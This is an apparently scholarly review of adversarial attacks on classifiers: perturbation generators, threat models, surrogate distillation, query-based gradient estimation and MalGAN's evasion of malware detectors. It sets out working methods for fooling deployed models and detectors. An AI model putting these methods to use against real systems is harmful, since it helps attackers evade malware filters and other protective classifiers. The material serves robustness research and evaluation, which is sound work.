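Baluja and Fischer found that both of their perturbation networks for photographs "mostly ignore the input" and add nearly the same pattern, in the same place, to every image, even though such a generator is supposed to tailor its perturbation to each one. When the target class was "soccer ball", the larger network added part of a ghostly soccer ball to the lower left corner of every photograph. However, two networks with the same target class learned quite different patterns.

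Because universal perturbations exist, a generator can score well by producing one pattern that fools the target on most images, regardless of the input. Training tends to find this solution early because averaging over a batch reinforces changes that would help on nearly every image and mostly cancels those that would help on only one. Once the shared pattern works, the images it already fools provide less training signal for learning anything else.

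The design of these networks made the shortcut easier. A perturbation network adds the output of its trained part to the photograph, so the trained part can ignore the photograph without making the result less similar to it. A network that redraws the image must encode its content to avoid an enormous similarity penalty, and can then use that information to place the attack. The redrawing networks did alter each photograph differently. Baluja and Fischer also point to their loss, which rewards keeping the target's ranking of the other classes. A patch in a corner probably disturbs that ranking less than changes in the middle of the picture. The larger network also ended in a layer with a separate weight for every pixel, which lets it draw a fixed shape at a fixed spot.

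Poursaeed and colleagues saw a milder version of this. Their untargeted per-image generator also settled on simple patterns that work on most images, although the patterns contained some features of the individual image. Against VGG-16, it did worse than their universal pattern at the same budget, 80.8% to 83.7%. Access to the image should never make the best achievable result worse, because a generator can always produce the same pattern for every image. Either training stopped short of the best solution or the convolutional design made a fixed pattern hard to produce. Against Inception-v3, the per-image generator did better than the universal pattern, 98.3% to 82.7%.

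Tailoring the perturbation to each image helped more in targeted attacks. Averaged over ten randomly chosen target classes, their per-image generator made Inception-v3 predict the target class 89.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for a universal pattern. A single pattern can often push photographs out of their own classes, but it is harder to push photographs of a thousand different things into the same class, and the patterns that succeed tend to look like that class. When Hayes and Danezis targeted "golf ball", their pattern had a visible golf-ball texture and fooled Inception-v3 65.4% of the time.

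A generator that has collapsed to one pattern is still useful to an attacker, who can simply save the pattern and discard the network. It is less useful for probing the target, because it has found only one of what may be very many weaknesses.

### Rewarding variety

NAG, the design of Mopuri and colleagues, makes finding many patterns the point of the exercise. Its generator reads ten random numbers and never sees the image. Left to the fooling reward alone, the generator could turn every random vector into the same effective pattern. NAG's loss therefore has a fooling term and a diversity term:

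L = −log(1 − q) + λ · L_d

Here q is the probability that the target assigns, after the perturbation, to the class it originally predicted. This term avoids the fading gradient of plain cross-entropy because its gradient with respect to that class's logit is q, which is large when the target is confident in that class and shrinks as the attack succeeds.

To compute L_d, the attacker generates a batch of perturbations and adds one to each image, then shuffles the perturbations and adds them to the original images again. This gives two copies of each image with different perturbations. L_d is minus the distance between the target's outputs for the two copies, summed over the batch. The generator gets a larger reward when two perturbations push the same image towards different wrong answers. NAG thus measures variety by its effect on the target, so two patterns that look different but lead to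 the same answers add nothing to the reward.

With λ = 1 and a budget of 10 brightness levels, the average fooling rate over 100 perturbations on seven ImageNet classifiers ranged from 77.6% for VGG-16 to 96.4% for CaffeNet. The standard deviations were between 1.6 and 2.8 points, so most of the perturbations worked about equally well. When Mopuri and colleagues moved in small steps from one random vector to another, the perturbations changed gradually and kept fooling the target throughout. This fits the idea that effective perturbations fill connected regions, with few isolated points.

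For variety, they counted how many labels it takes to cover 95% of the target's answers on perturbed images. Against VGG-F the figure was 257 for NAG and 173 for the older iterative method. Changing λ moved both measures, here against ResNet-50:

| Weight on diversity, λ | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |

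The term clearly has an effect, since increasing its weight a hundredfold added 95 labels and lowered the fooling rate by 13 points. However, the experiment has no run with λ = 0, so it doesn't show what would have happened without the term. The label count is also only an indirect measure of how much the patterns differ, because a single pattern can make the classifier assign many different labels to different photographs.

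The generator of Hayes and Danezis allows a rough comparison, since it also takes random numbers as input but has no diversity term. It did not collapse completely. Pairs of its ImageNet patterns never scored above 0.8 during training on a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical. On small colour photographs, a generator given changing random input performed within a point of one given the same input every time. Some variety therefore seems to arise without a diversity term and without hurting performance, and NAG's term adds more.

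The generator also needs enough images to learn a shared pattern. When Mopuri and colleagues trained against ResNet-152, the fooling rate was 61.5% with 1,000 photographs, 87.2% with 10,000 and 91.2% with 50,000. With few photographs, the generator presumably learns patterns that work on those photographs but less well on others.

### Images with no original

Some generators create a new image of a requested class, such as a 7, instead of altering an original image, so they have no perturbation budget. They succeed if the target classifies the image as something else.

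Tsai (2018), in *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs*, trains such a generator, called Adaptive GAN, with a discriminator and a frozen target. Its inputs are the class to draw, the class the target should predict, and random noise. With cross-entropy as the attack loss, the images drifted toward the class the target was meant to predict. For example, 1s and 7s meant to be classified as 2 developed spots at the top and bottom and began to look like 2s. Tsai then changed the loss to count only images that had not yet fooled the target. Raising the target's confidence in an image that already fooled it no longer lowered the loss, and the drift largely stopped.

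Adaptive GAN can also retrain an existing image generator, which takes only a few epochs. Tsai reports success rates of 64.2% against a hardened classifier of digits and 61.9% against one of small colour photographs, both publicly available. He stresses that these rates are not comparable with those of attacks constrained by a budget, and he admits that some of the pictures are unconvincing.

To control the drift, Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, first train an ordinary generator to produce realistic images of each class, then copy it. The original stays fixed while the copy trains on two terms. One rewards the copy for fooling the frozen target, and the other penalises the distance between the copy's output and the original's for the same noise and requested class. The copy fooled four ordinary digit classifiers 98.7% to 99.9% of the time, and four clothing classifiers 96.1%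 to 99.9% of the time.

*AT-GAN* also claims to prove that, under ideal conditions, the images it generates follow almost the same distribution as real data. That can't be strictly true with these success rates. A good digit classifier gets about 1% of real digits wrong. If it gets 99% of another collection wrong, the two collections must differ greatly, however similar they look to a person. The proof wrongly assumes that a small change to every image makes only a small change in the probability density.

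A harder problem with these generators is establishing that the target misclassified an image. *AT-GAN* defines success using an oracle that always gives an image's true class. No such oracle exists, so in practice the attacker treats the requested class as the true one. If the attacker requests a 7 and the generator produces something closer to a 2, the target correctly classifies it as a 2 and the attacker counts a success. Tsai's digits were drifting toward this kind of false success.

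The obvious remedy is to ask people, as *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) did for images made by altering the internal settings of Style-GAN, an image generator. Three online workers labelled each of 4,800 images, mostly of scenes such as rooms and buildings, and their majority vote matched the intended class 99.2% of the time. The rate was 99.7% for changes to the noise input and 98.7% for coarse changes of style, which left a few images unrecognisable.

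That is less reassuring for a strong target than for a weak one that falls for nearly everything. Suppose 1% of a generator's images show the wrong class and a robust classifier disagrees with the requested class on 2% of the generator's images. Up to half of the apparent successes could then be the generator's mistakes. Human checkers therefore need to look at the images that fooled the classifier, because mislabelled images are concentrated there. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) did this even for a standard attack with a budget. Three members of the research group labelled all 2,629 images with which AutoAttack, a suite of per-input attacks, had fooled their best classifier, along with the clean versions.

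*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) counts an altered image as an adversarial example only if people most often give it the same label as the original, the classifier gives it a different one, and people rate it as hardly more "modified" than real images. When 346 participants judged images from six attacks that have no pixel budget, all six attacks failed to be imperceptible. An image can look modified and still clearly show its original class. The definition excludes images made from scratch because they have no original to compare labels with.

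For those images, the attacker has only the requested class and a vote by human labelers to determine the true class. The vote works as long as people are harder to fool than the classifier. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports perturbations that mislead people who see an image only briefly, but are small enough that anyone with time to look again can see the original class. The paper notes that an attack that worked on people with unlimited time would need a better source of truth than human labels.

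## What does each threat model let the attacker know, and when?

A threat model is a statement of the conditions the attacker works under, and a success rate means little without it. For a generator, it covers the attacker's goal (any wrong class, or one chosen class), what the attacker knows about the target, what access the attacker has to it, and the perturbation budget.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is usually either impossible to test or trivially false. For instance, if the claim sets no limit on the size of the change to the input, any large enough change would refute it. They also argue that an attack must stay within the stated threat model to refute a claim. If the claim is that a defence withstands ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, fooling it with a small ℓ∞ change is worth knowing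 about but doesn't refute the claim. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that success rates from different threat models or goals can't be compared directly.

### Two periods of access

An attack is usually called white-box if the attacker has the target's weights and black-box if not. One label is enough for PGD, which uses the target only while altering an image. It is not enough for a generator, because the attacker may have the target's weights while fitting the generator's parameters θ but no access to the target when the generator alters new inputs.

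Every attack ends with the attacker submitting the altered input to the target classifier. In *SoK*, their review of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) count only the queries an attacker can make before that submission, and the table does the same.

| Threat model | Available in training | Needed in use | Realistic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights and gradients | Weights and gradients, for each new input | The attacker downloads a published model and runs PGD on it for every image |
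| Semi-white-box | Weights and gradients | Nothing | The attacker trains a generator on a published model, then gives the generator to people who don't have the model |
| Score queries | Scores for inputs the attacker chooses | Nothing for a generator, more queries for a per-input attack | A paid interface returns a probability for each class |
| Label queries | Only the predicted label for each input | Nothing for a generator, more queries for a per-input attack | A face-recognition service answers "match" or "no match" |
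| Transfer without queries | A surrogate's weights, and nothing from the target | Nothing | A malware filter runs on a victim's computer, where the attacker can't test files |

The face-recognition and malware cases come from Suya and colleagues. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) give a strict version of the last row, in which the attacker has full access to one or more surrogates and sends the target no queries while making the adversarial examples.

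The last three rows run from more information to less, but published success rates don't always follow that order. Some interfaces return scores for only the few most likely classes, which puts them between the score and label rows. Suya and colleagues adapted existing attacks to that setting and beat everything published for it, but still did worse than attacks that see only the label. An attacker with a few scores could ignore them and run the label-only attack, so this access must be at least as dangerous as label-only access. The attacks that use a few scores do worse only because researchers have worked less on such interfaces.

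Black-box attackers also differ in how many queries they can make. If each of the 600,000 evaluations in the earlier training example took a query, training would take two months under a limit of 10,000 queries a day, and the owner might notice or update the model in that time. An attacker who owns the hardware on which the model runs can query the model without limit, but can't see the weights if they are encrypted in a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor.

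The table leaves out the attacker's data, whose quality and quantity Suya and colleagues treat as two further dimensions. Data matters more for a generator than for PGD, which needs only the image it will alter. In their black-box experiments, Xiao and colleagues assume the attacker knows nothing about the target's training data, and use images that don't overlap with it. Those images presumably still came from the same collections of digits and small photographs. Someone attacking an unfamiliar medical classifier might not have images so similar to its training data.

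### How the NIST taxonomy divides access

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It treats query access as a capability, separate from knowledge, which has three levels. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it but may have query access. A gray-box attacker has knowledge between these extremes, such as knowing the model's parameters but not its training data.

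Read strictly, that example changes how some familiar attacks are classified. Many published models come without their training data, so someone who downloads one and trains a generator through it is a gray-box attacker in NIST's classification and a white-box attacker in the table's. The table's distinction is more useful for generators because the training signal passes through the classifier's weights, and an attacker who has them can compute every gradient without having seen any training images.

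Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by stage, but their stages are the target's training and deployment. A generator attacks a model that is already trained, so the generator's own training and its later use both fall in the deployment stage. The taxonomy doesn't separate the two. Its closest term is "functional attack", which means an attack optimised for a set of data instead of for each data point. They apply the term to universal perturbations, but the definition also fits a trained generator.

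Sources disagree less about the lower rows. The NIST taxonomy includes score-based attacks, decision-based attacks (where the attacker sees only labels) and attacks that transfer from a substitute model. Carlini and colleagues use a coarser scheme of goals, knowledge and capabilities, which puts query access under knowledge and the budget under capabilities. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes a fourth level, "no-box", close to the table's last row, where the attacker has no knowledge of the model or direct access to it.

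Wang and colleagues use the same three black-box classes as NIST but classify generators as transfer attacks, because they test each generator on models other than the one it was trained against. The same trained generator can therefore count as white-box or black-box, depending on which classifier the attacker attacks with it.

### What "semi-white-box" leaves out

Xiao and colleagues named their setting "semi-whitebox" because their generator needs the target only until training ends. Baluja and Fischer had already described the same property without naming it. The term accurately describes how the trained generator is used, but it is misleading about the attacker because it suggests roughly half the access, and training requires all the weights. If the owner keeps the weights secret, the attacker can use neither this attack nor PGD and has to fall back on one of the lower rows.

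*On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) describes a trained attack network as being at a disadvantage to PGD, which can use the model again for every new input. The two methods do differ in this way, but an attacker who had the weights to train the generator can usually keep a copy, use the generator for most images and run PGD on those where it fails to fool the classifier.

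A trained generator doesn't need access to the target, which matters when the attacker's access ends. Suppose a contractor can run a company's classifier on the company's computers for a month. After the contract ends, the contractor can no longer run PGD on that classifier, but a generator trained during the month works for as long as the model stays the same. Not needing access also matters when the person using the generator isn't the one who trained it. Neither advantage requires a neural network, though. A saved universal perturbation also works without the target, and so do adversarial images made in advance with PGD, although those cover only the images the attacker already had.

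Other papers use "semi-white box" differently. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* and *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) both treat it as another name for gray-box. NIST uses gray-box to mean partial knowledge, but the attacker in this setting has complete knowledge during training and needs none afterwards. Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2019), in *A Computationally Efficient Method for Defending Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks*, use "semi-white box" for an attacker who knows everything about the classifier but not about the defence in front of it. Stating what the attacker needs in each period, as in "weights in training, nothing in use", avoids the confusion.

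### Does it help to see inside the target?

An attacker with the weights can also read the activations of the target's hidden layers, which Baluja and Fischer call "insider" information. In their digit experiment, described earlier, using activations from the last hidden layer increased the rate at which the classifier ranked the chosen class first by an average of only 0.9 points.

The effect on the original class's rank was more consistent. Among successful attacks, the share that kept the original class in second place rose by 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points in all nine combinations of generator design and similarity penalty. Baluja and Fischer speculate that the activations help the generator preserve the target's original ranking, which is plausible because the layer they come from is one step from the logits.

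This version of the generator loses the design's main convenience because it needs the target's hidden activations for every new image, which puts it in the first row of the table. Keeping white-box access indefinitely raised the attacker's success rate by less than a point on average. The test covered only digits and one layer (the convolutional layers have too many units to be practical as input), so access to more of the network might help more on photographs. The generator also received the activations only once, for the clean image. PGD makes much better use of continued access because it gets a new gradient after every change to the image.

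### What freezing assumes about the defender

An attacker who has downloaded a copy of the target can choose to freeze it while training the generator, but does not control the deployed model. The attack works as planned only if the deployed model is still the version the generator trained against and its owner does nothing in response.

Updating the target can make a saved perturbation fail, as the two-input target from earlier shows. Its margin was 2x₁ − x₂, and after two steps the generator had learned to add (−0.55, 0.46), which took the margin at (1, 0.5) from 1.5 to −0.06. Suppose the owner retrains the target and its margin becomes 2x₁ + x₂ − 1. The input (1, 0.5) still has a margin of 1.5, but the saved perturbation now lowers it only to 0.86, so the attack fails. The new target is no more robust than the old one, since with changes of up to 0.6 in each coordinate, the lowest margin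 an attacker can reach from this input is −0.3 for both versions. A generator retrained on the new weights would soon learn to lower x₂ instead of raising it, and the attack would succeed again.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will change, lists the deployed version as something an attacker may or may not know. It also lists whether an attack survives fine-tuning, replacement of the model or a rollback to an earlier version. The usual experiment with generators tests none of this, because it attacks the same classifier the generator was trained against.

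How much protection an update gives depends on whether the attacker can get the new weights. Baluja and Fischer say their generators for photographs train in hours, while the classifier takes weeks, so an owner who retrains and publishes the new weights gains very little time. Keeping the weights secret gains more, but Carlini and colleagues say a defender should rely on a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker with query access cannot extract any information about it. The weights of a large classifier fit both conditions poorly, because replacing them takes weeks of training and every answer the classifier gives reveals something about the function they compute. This is a good reason to evaluate a model with secret weights against white-box attacks too.

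The owner can also respond without changing the weights, for example by blocking an account or putting a detector in front of the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 study of broken defences, sets adaptive attacks as the standard for testing such changes and defines them as attacks built after the defence is complete and with knowledge of it. If the defender then modifies the defence, the attacker has to take the new version into account. A generator trained before the change doesn't meet that standard, so its failure afterwards is weak evidence that the change worked.

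### A frozen target and an unaware attacker

An attacker may or may not know that a frozen classifier has a defence. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A "zero-knowledge" attacker doesn't know that the detector exists. A "limited-knowledge" attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but doesn't have the detector itself. A "perfect-knowledge" attacker has the detector's parameters.

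One of the defences retrains a digit classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. When the unaware attacker made examples on the undefended classifier, the defence flagged 98.5% of them. When the aware attacker ran the same algorithm directly on the defended classifier, the attack succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 change grew only from 2.05 to 2.26. The defended classifier's weights were fixed in both tests, and the results differed because the attacker optimised against a different model in each.

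Xiao and colleagues used the unaware attacker for their main tests on defended classifiers, and they acknowledge that this is the weaker threat model. They trained each generator against an undefended network, then tested its outputs on adversarially trained networks of the same architecture. They report some of these results as "semi-whitebox", but the generators never received gradients from the defended networks. Under the table's definitions, this is transfer without queries, with the undefended network as the surrogate.

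They reason that an attack that still works under these conditions must be strong. That is sound for attacks that succeed, but failed attacks are much less informative, because a generator trained on the defended network itself might have succeeded on the same images.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues argued that there is "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They explain that Carlini and Wagner had included this attacker only to show that some defences failed even against it, and that the two regret not having said so. They object to defenders who claim robustness because their defence withstands such an attacker. This objection applies less to Xiao and colleagues, who were comparing attacks, but it applies to anyone who cites the low attack success rates they reported as proof that the defences work.

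Sahay and colleagues justify assuming an unaware attacker by arguing that a software update can change a defence instantly and leave the attacker's knowledge out of date. That can happen, but the protection lasts only until the attacker learns of the change. Their results also show how misleading this threat model can be. Their defence compresses each image with a network trained to remove adversarial noise, and they attack it with the single-step FGSM. The table gives the share of correctly classified digits that stayed correct, averaged over budgets from 0.01 to 0.50.

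| Source of the gradient | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| The target classifier | 16.0% | 97.1% |
| A surrogate | 19.2% | 75.9% |

Having the target's weights made the attack slightly stronger when there was no defence, but against the defence, an attacker with only a surrogate did far more damage than one with the target's weights. Sahay and colleagues attribute this to the defence being trained to filter out noise based on the target's own gradient. They point out that even an attacker who has the target's weights could exploit this weakness by using a surrogate instead.

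## How can a generator be trained when the target returns only its outputs?

Only one of the three factors in the generator's gradient, the target's input Jacobian, requires the target's weights. An attacker who lacks those weights can use the Jacobian of a copy of the target, estimate the Jacobian's effect from extra queries, or do without it by treating each outcome as a reward.

### Copying the target

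In distillation, the attacker queries the target, collects its answers and trains a surrogate to give the same ones. The attacker has the surrogate's weights, so gradients can pass through it to the generator. Xiao and colleagues tested two versions. The static version has four steps:

1. The attacker collects a set of images.
2. The attacker queries the target on each image and saves the output.
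3. The surrogate trains to minimise the cross-entropy between its own outputs and the saved ones.
4. The attacker freezes the surrogate and trains the generator against it, exactly as in a white-box attack.

The dynamic version repeats two steps:

1. With the surrogate fixed, the attacker updates the generator and the discriminator.
2. With the generator fixed, the attacker queries the target on the newly altered images, then updates the surrogate on those answers and on the answers for the clean images.

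Each round resumes training the generator and the surrogate with their weights from the previous round. The target stays frozen and only returns outputs for queries, unlike in alternating training, where the classifier under attack also learns.

The table shows how often the target predicted the attacker's chosen class. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Target | Static | Dynamic |
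|---|---|---|
| Digits, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| Digits, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| Digits, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

With the target's real weights, the success rate on the Wide ResNet was 99.3%. For digits, static distillation worked best on model C, which had the same architecture as the surrogate. A surrogate with the target's architecture probably resembles it more closely on inputs that neither was trained on.

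Static distillation does badly because many different surrogates can match the target on clean images. The two-input target has margin 2x₁ − x₂. Suppose every clean input has x₂ = x₁/2, as (1, 0.5) does. A surrogate with margin 3x₂ then gives the same margin as the target on every clean input, but its gradient is (0, 3) and the target's is (2, −1). A generator trained through this surrogate learns to lower x₂. Lowering x₂ by 0.6 at (1, 0.5) takes the surrogate's margin from 1.5 to −0.3, so the attack succeeds on the surrogate, but it raises the target's margin from 1.5 to 2.1.

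In dynamic distillation, the attacker would send that altered input, (1, −0.1), to the target and get back 2.1. The only surrogate of the form ax₁ + bx₂ that gives 1.5 at (1, 0.5) and 2.1 at (1, −0.1) is 2x₁ − x₂, which is the target itself. The generator, trained through the corrected surrogate, learns to lower x₁ and raise x₂, which can reduce the target's margin to −0.3.

Natural photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so the target's outputs on clean images don't determine how its scores change when an image is perturbed. Training the generator makes this problem worse, because the generator is trained to find inputs on which the surrogate fails, and some of those failures occur only because the surrogate copies the target badly there. A deep network needs many rounds of correction, because the generator shifts to new inputs once the surrogate has been corrected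 on the old ones.

The dynamic version still relies on transfer, although Xiao and colleagues present it as an attack that doesn't, because the generator gets every gradient from the surrogate and has to fool a different model. The queries make transfer more likely by correcting the surrogate on the inputs that the generator produces.

Dynamic distillation also takes many more queries than static distillation. If the attacker queries every altered image on every pass, the earlier example takes 600,000 queries, plus 10,000 for the clean images. Static distillation needs only the 10,000. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, criticise dynamic distillation for this reason, and add that the attacker has to repeat the queries for each new target. Some per-input attacks also update a surrogate with queries as they run, including LeBA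 and Simulator, both described in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026).

### Distilling from labels

Distillation works even when the target returns only a label. MalGAN, Hu and Tan's malware generator, attacks detectors that return only "malware" or "benign". It represents a program as 160 binary values, each recording whether the program calls a particular system function. The attacker knows which functions the detector uses as features but nothing else about it.

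The generator takes this list and ten random numbers, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each function. If the number is above 0.5, the attacker adds that function to the program. The generator can't remove functions, because removing one might break the malware. Rounding to 0 or 1 would block the gradient, so the detector gets the rounded list while the generator trains on the unrounded one.

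At each step, the detector labels a batch of altered malware and a batch of benign programs. The surrogate trains on those labels, whether or not they are correct, and the generator then trains to lower the probability the surrogate assigns to "malware". Hu and Tan tested this method, MalGAN, on six detectors, which caught between 92% and 96% of unaltered malware in the test set. When MalGAN and the detectors shared training data, none caught more than 0.2% of the altered malware. With separate training data, the highest detection rate was 2.1%, for a decision tree.

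The six classifiers included decision trees and random forests. The outputs of these two change in jumps, so even an attacker who has the whole model gets no useful gradient from them. A surrogate solves this problem too. The near-zero detection rates are less surprising than they look, though, because the generator can add any number of functions.

MalGAN also needs many labels from the detector. When the detector was a random forest, its detection rate approached zero near the 40th pass over the training data. The training set held about 108,000 programs, about 30% of them malware, so 40 passes would produce about 1.3 million altered programs for the detector to label. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) also uses a surrogate trained on the detector's labels, but adds a second detector alongside it.

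### Can distillation guarantee success?

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, prove that a distillation attack succeeds within a fixed number of rounds if certain conditions hold. Their attack works on one image at a time and has no generator. The attacker first trains a small surrogate on the target's answers for that image and for 299 similar ones. Each round then goes as follows:

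1. The attacker looks for an altered image that fools the surrogate.
2. The attacker queries the target on it, and stops if the target is fooled.
3. Otherwise, the attacker adds the failed attempt and the target's answer to the training data, and retrains the surrogate.
4. The attacker shrinks the search region to a neighbourhood of the failed attempt, with a radius of 0.99 times the distance between the last two attempts.

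The proof relies on successive attempts getting closer together. Retraining makes the surrogate agree with the target on the previous attempt, with confidence margin c. If the surrogate's gradient norm never exceeds γ, its label can't change within a distance of c/γ. Once successive attempts are closer than this, the surrogate must give the new attempt the same label as the previous one. If the new attempt fools the surrogate, that label is wrong. The target gave the previous attempt the same label, so it must have misclassified that attempt.

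The number of rounds depends on how long the distance takes to shrink from the budget ε to c/γ. For example, when ε is 0.125 and c/γ is 0.01, this takes about 250 rounds.

The theorem depends on the attacker being able to fool the surrogate in every round. Against a target that is robust around the image, this condition must eventually fail, because the surrogate learns the correct label for each failed attempt, and by the same argument nothing close enough to the last attempt can fool it. The theorem therefore shows only that an attacker who keeps fooling the surrogate will fool the target within a known number of rounds, not that every classifier can be fooled. Chistyakova and Pautov hope to weaken the condition in later work.

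The new attack fooled a ResNet-50 on all 100 ImageNet photographs tested, using only labels and about 488 queries per photograph. Older label-only attacks also fooled it every time with a similar number of queries, but their largest pixel change averaged between 0.180 and 0.551, compared with 0.153 for the new attack. Even 0.153 is about 39 brightness levels, more than twice the usual 16. The proof also doesn't extend directly to a generator, which needs a surrogate that is accurate around thousands of images at once.

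### Estimating the gradient from differences

An attacker who gets scores can measure the gradient without a surrogate. For a small step μ in a direction v, the loss changes by approximately the step size times the slope in that direction:

L(x′ + μv) ≈ L(x′) + μ · ⟨∇L, v⟩

Here ⟨∇L, v⟩ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. Rearranging gives the finite-difference estimator:

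⟨∇L, v⟩ ≈ [L(x′ + μv) − L(x′)] / μ

If v is 1 for one pixel value and 0 for all the others, the result is that pixel value's entry in the gradient.

For the two-input target, let the loss be the margin and the step size μ be 0.1. The target returns 1.5 at (1, 0.5), 1.7 at (1.1, 0.5) and 1.4 at (1, 0.6). Dividing the changes from 1.5 by 0.1 gives (2, −1), which is the exact gradient because the target is linear. The attacker passes this gradient back through the generator as if backpropagation through the target had produced it.

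For a deep network the estimate is only approximate, and its accuracy depends on the step size μ. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) note in *Prior Convictions* that smaller steps are more accurate in principle but more vulnerable to noise and limited precision. If a service rounds its scores to two decimals, a step too small to change the second decimal gives an estimate of zero.

The main problem is the number of queries. Estimating the gradient for one 224 by 224 colour image takes 150,528 queries, one for each pixel value, plus one at the starting point. Stepping both up and down from each value reduces the error but doubles the number of queries. *Query-Efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that this two-sided method takes more than 20,000 queries even for the much smaller images in tiny-ImageNet. A generator needs a new estimate for every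 image at every step, so the earlier example of 60 passes over 10,000 images would take about 90 billion queries even with one-sided steps.

A cheaper method tries m random directions u₁ to uₘ and averages the results:

∇L ≈ (1/m) · Σ [L(x′ + μuᵢ) − L(x′)] / μ · uᵢ

Each term measures the slope along one direction and multiplies the direction by that slope. If the entries of u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the errors cancel on average. In the two-input example, the slope along (1, 1) is 1, which gives (1, 1), and the slope along (1, −1) is 3, which gives (3, −3). The first estimate has the wrong sign for x₂, but the average of the two is (2, −1).

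A gradient estimated from far fewer directions than pixels is mostly noise, but an attack can succeed even with a very noisy estimate. Ilyas and colleagues gave a random 20% of the gradient's entries the correct sign and chose the other signs at random. A single FGSM step with these signs caused errors on more than 60% of ImageNet photographs.

"Prior Convictions: Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Bandits and Priors" reduces the number of queries needed to estimate gradients by using two regularities. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values, and successive gradients in the same attack are usually very similar. Against Inception-v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image, the existing random-direction attack, NES, took an average of 1,735 queries when it succeeded and failed on 22.2% of images. Using both regularities cut the average to 1,117 queries and the failure rate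 to 4.6%. The similarity between neighbouring pixels should help in training a generator too. The similarity between successive gradients probably helps less, because successive training steps use different images.

Du and colleagues train a network to predict gradients, using images and their gradients on several classifiers that the attacker holds. During an attack on a new target, the attacker periodically queries it to measure a few of the gradient's most important entries and uses them to correct the network. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses queries in place of the gradient in an attack based on a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

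### A generator trained on estimates

*MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) trained a generator on gradient estimates in order to copy a classifier, not to fool it. The generator turns random numbers into synthetic images, and a clone learns to match the target's scores on them. The generator's reward is the disagreement between target and clone, so it keeps producing images the clone can still learn from. The method involves no original image, perturbation budget or intended wrong label.

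The generator has millions of weights, so estimating the gradient for the weights directly would be very expensive. Kariyappa and colleagues instead estimate it for the generator's output, which has only 3,072 values for a CIFAR-10 image, and use ordinary backpropagation for the rest. (They actually take the estimate just before the final tanh, so that the small steps can't produce invalid pixel values.)

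With ten random directions, a generator update takes 11 queries per image. Each round has one generator update and five clone updates, each using 128 images, so a round takes 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries. The default budget of 30 million queries allows about 14,600 rounds.

The clones reached 91% to 99% of the target's accuracy on four sets of small images. Kariyappa and colleagues then repeated the training with exact gradients to measure how much the estimated gradients had reduced the clones' accuracy. With 1.25 million to 20 million queries, exact gradients improved the clone's accuracy by 3.8% on average. With 30 million, the difference was negligible. More accurate estimates didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, estimating each gradient from ten directions worked better than using twenty, which left fewer queries for training the clone.

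This is good evidence that a generator can learn from noisy estimates, at least on small images. An attacker could use the same method with a loss that rewards fooling the target, but the experiments don't test that. Fooling the target within a budget may be harder, because the generator has to find specific weaknesses near given images. An attacker who has trained a good clone could also use it as a surrogate and train an adversarial generator through it without querying the target again.

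### Treating the outcome as a reward

Another approach is to treat the target's response as a reward and train the generator with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Baluja and Fischer suggested this in a footnote, although their own experiments all used the target's gradients. Researchers often use rewards in a similar way to train text generators.

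REINFORCE needs a generator whose output is random. For a given image, let p(a) be the probability that the generator produces perturbation a, and let R(a) be 1 if a fools the target and 0 if not. The expected reward is

J = Σ p(a) · R(a)

summed over all possible perturbations. Only p depends on the generator's weights θ, so the gradient of J with respect to θ is Σ ∇p(a) · R(a). The gradient of log p is ∇p divided by p, so ∇p(a) can be replaced by p(a) · ∇log p(a):

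∇J = Σ p(a) · R(a) · ∇log p(a)

This is an average over the perturbations that the generator produces. The attacker can estimate it by drawing n of them and querying the target on each:

∇J ≈ (1/n) · Σ R(aᵢ) · ∇log p(aᵢ)

The gradient ∇log p(aᵢ) depends only on the generator, so backpropagation can compute it. The target is needed only to compute the reward R(aᵢ), which doesn't have to be differentiable, so the target's predicted label is enough. Each update makes the generator more likely to produce the perturbations that fooled the target.

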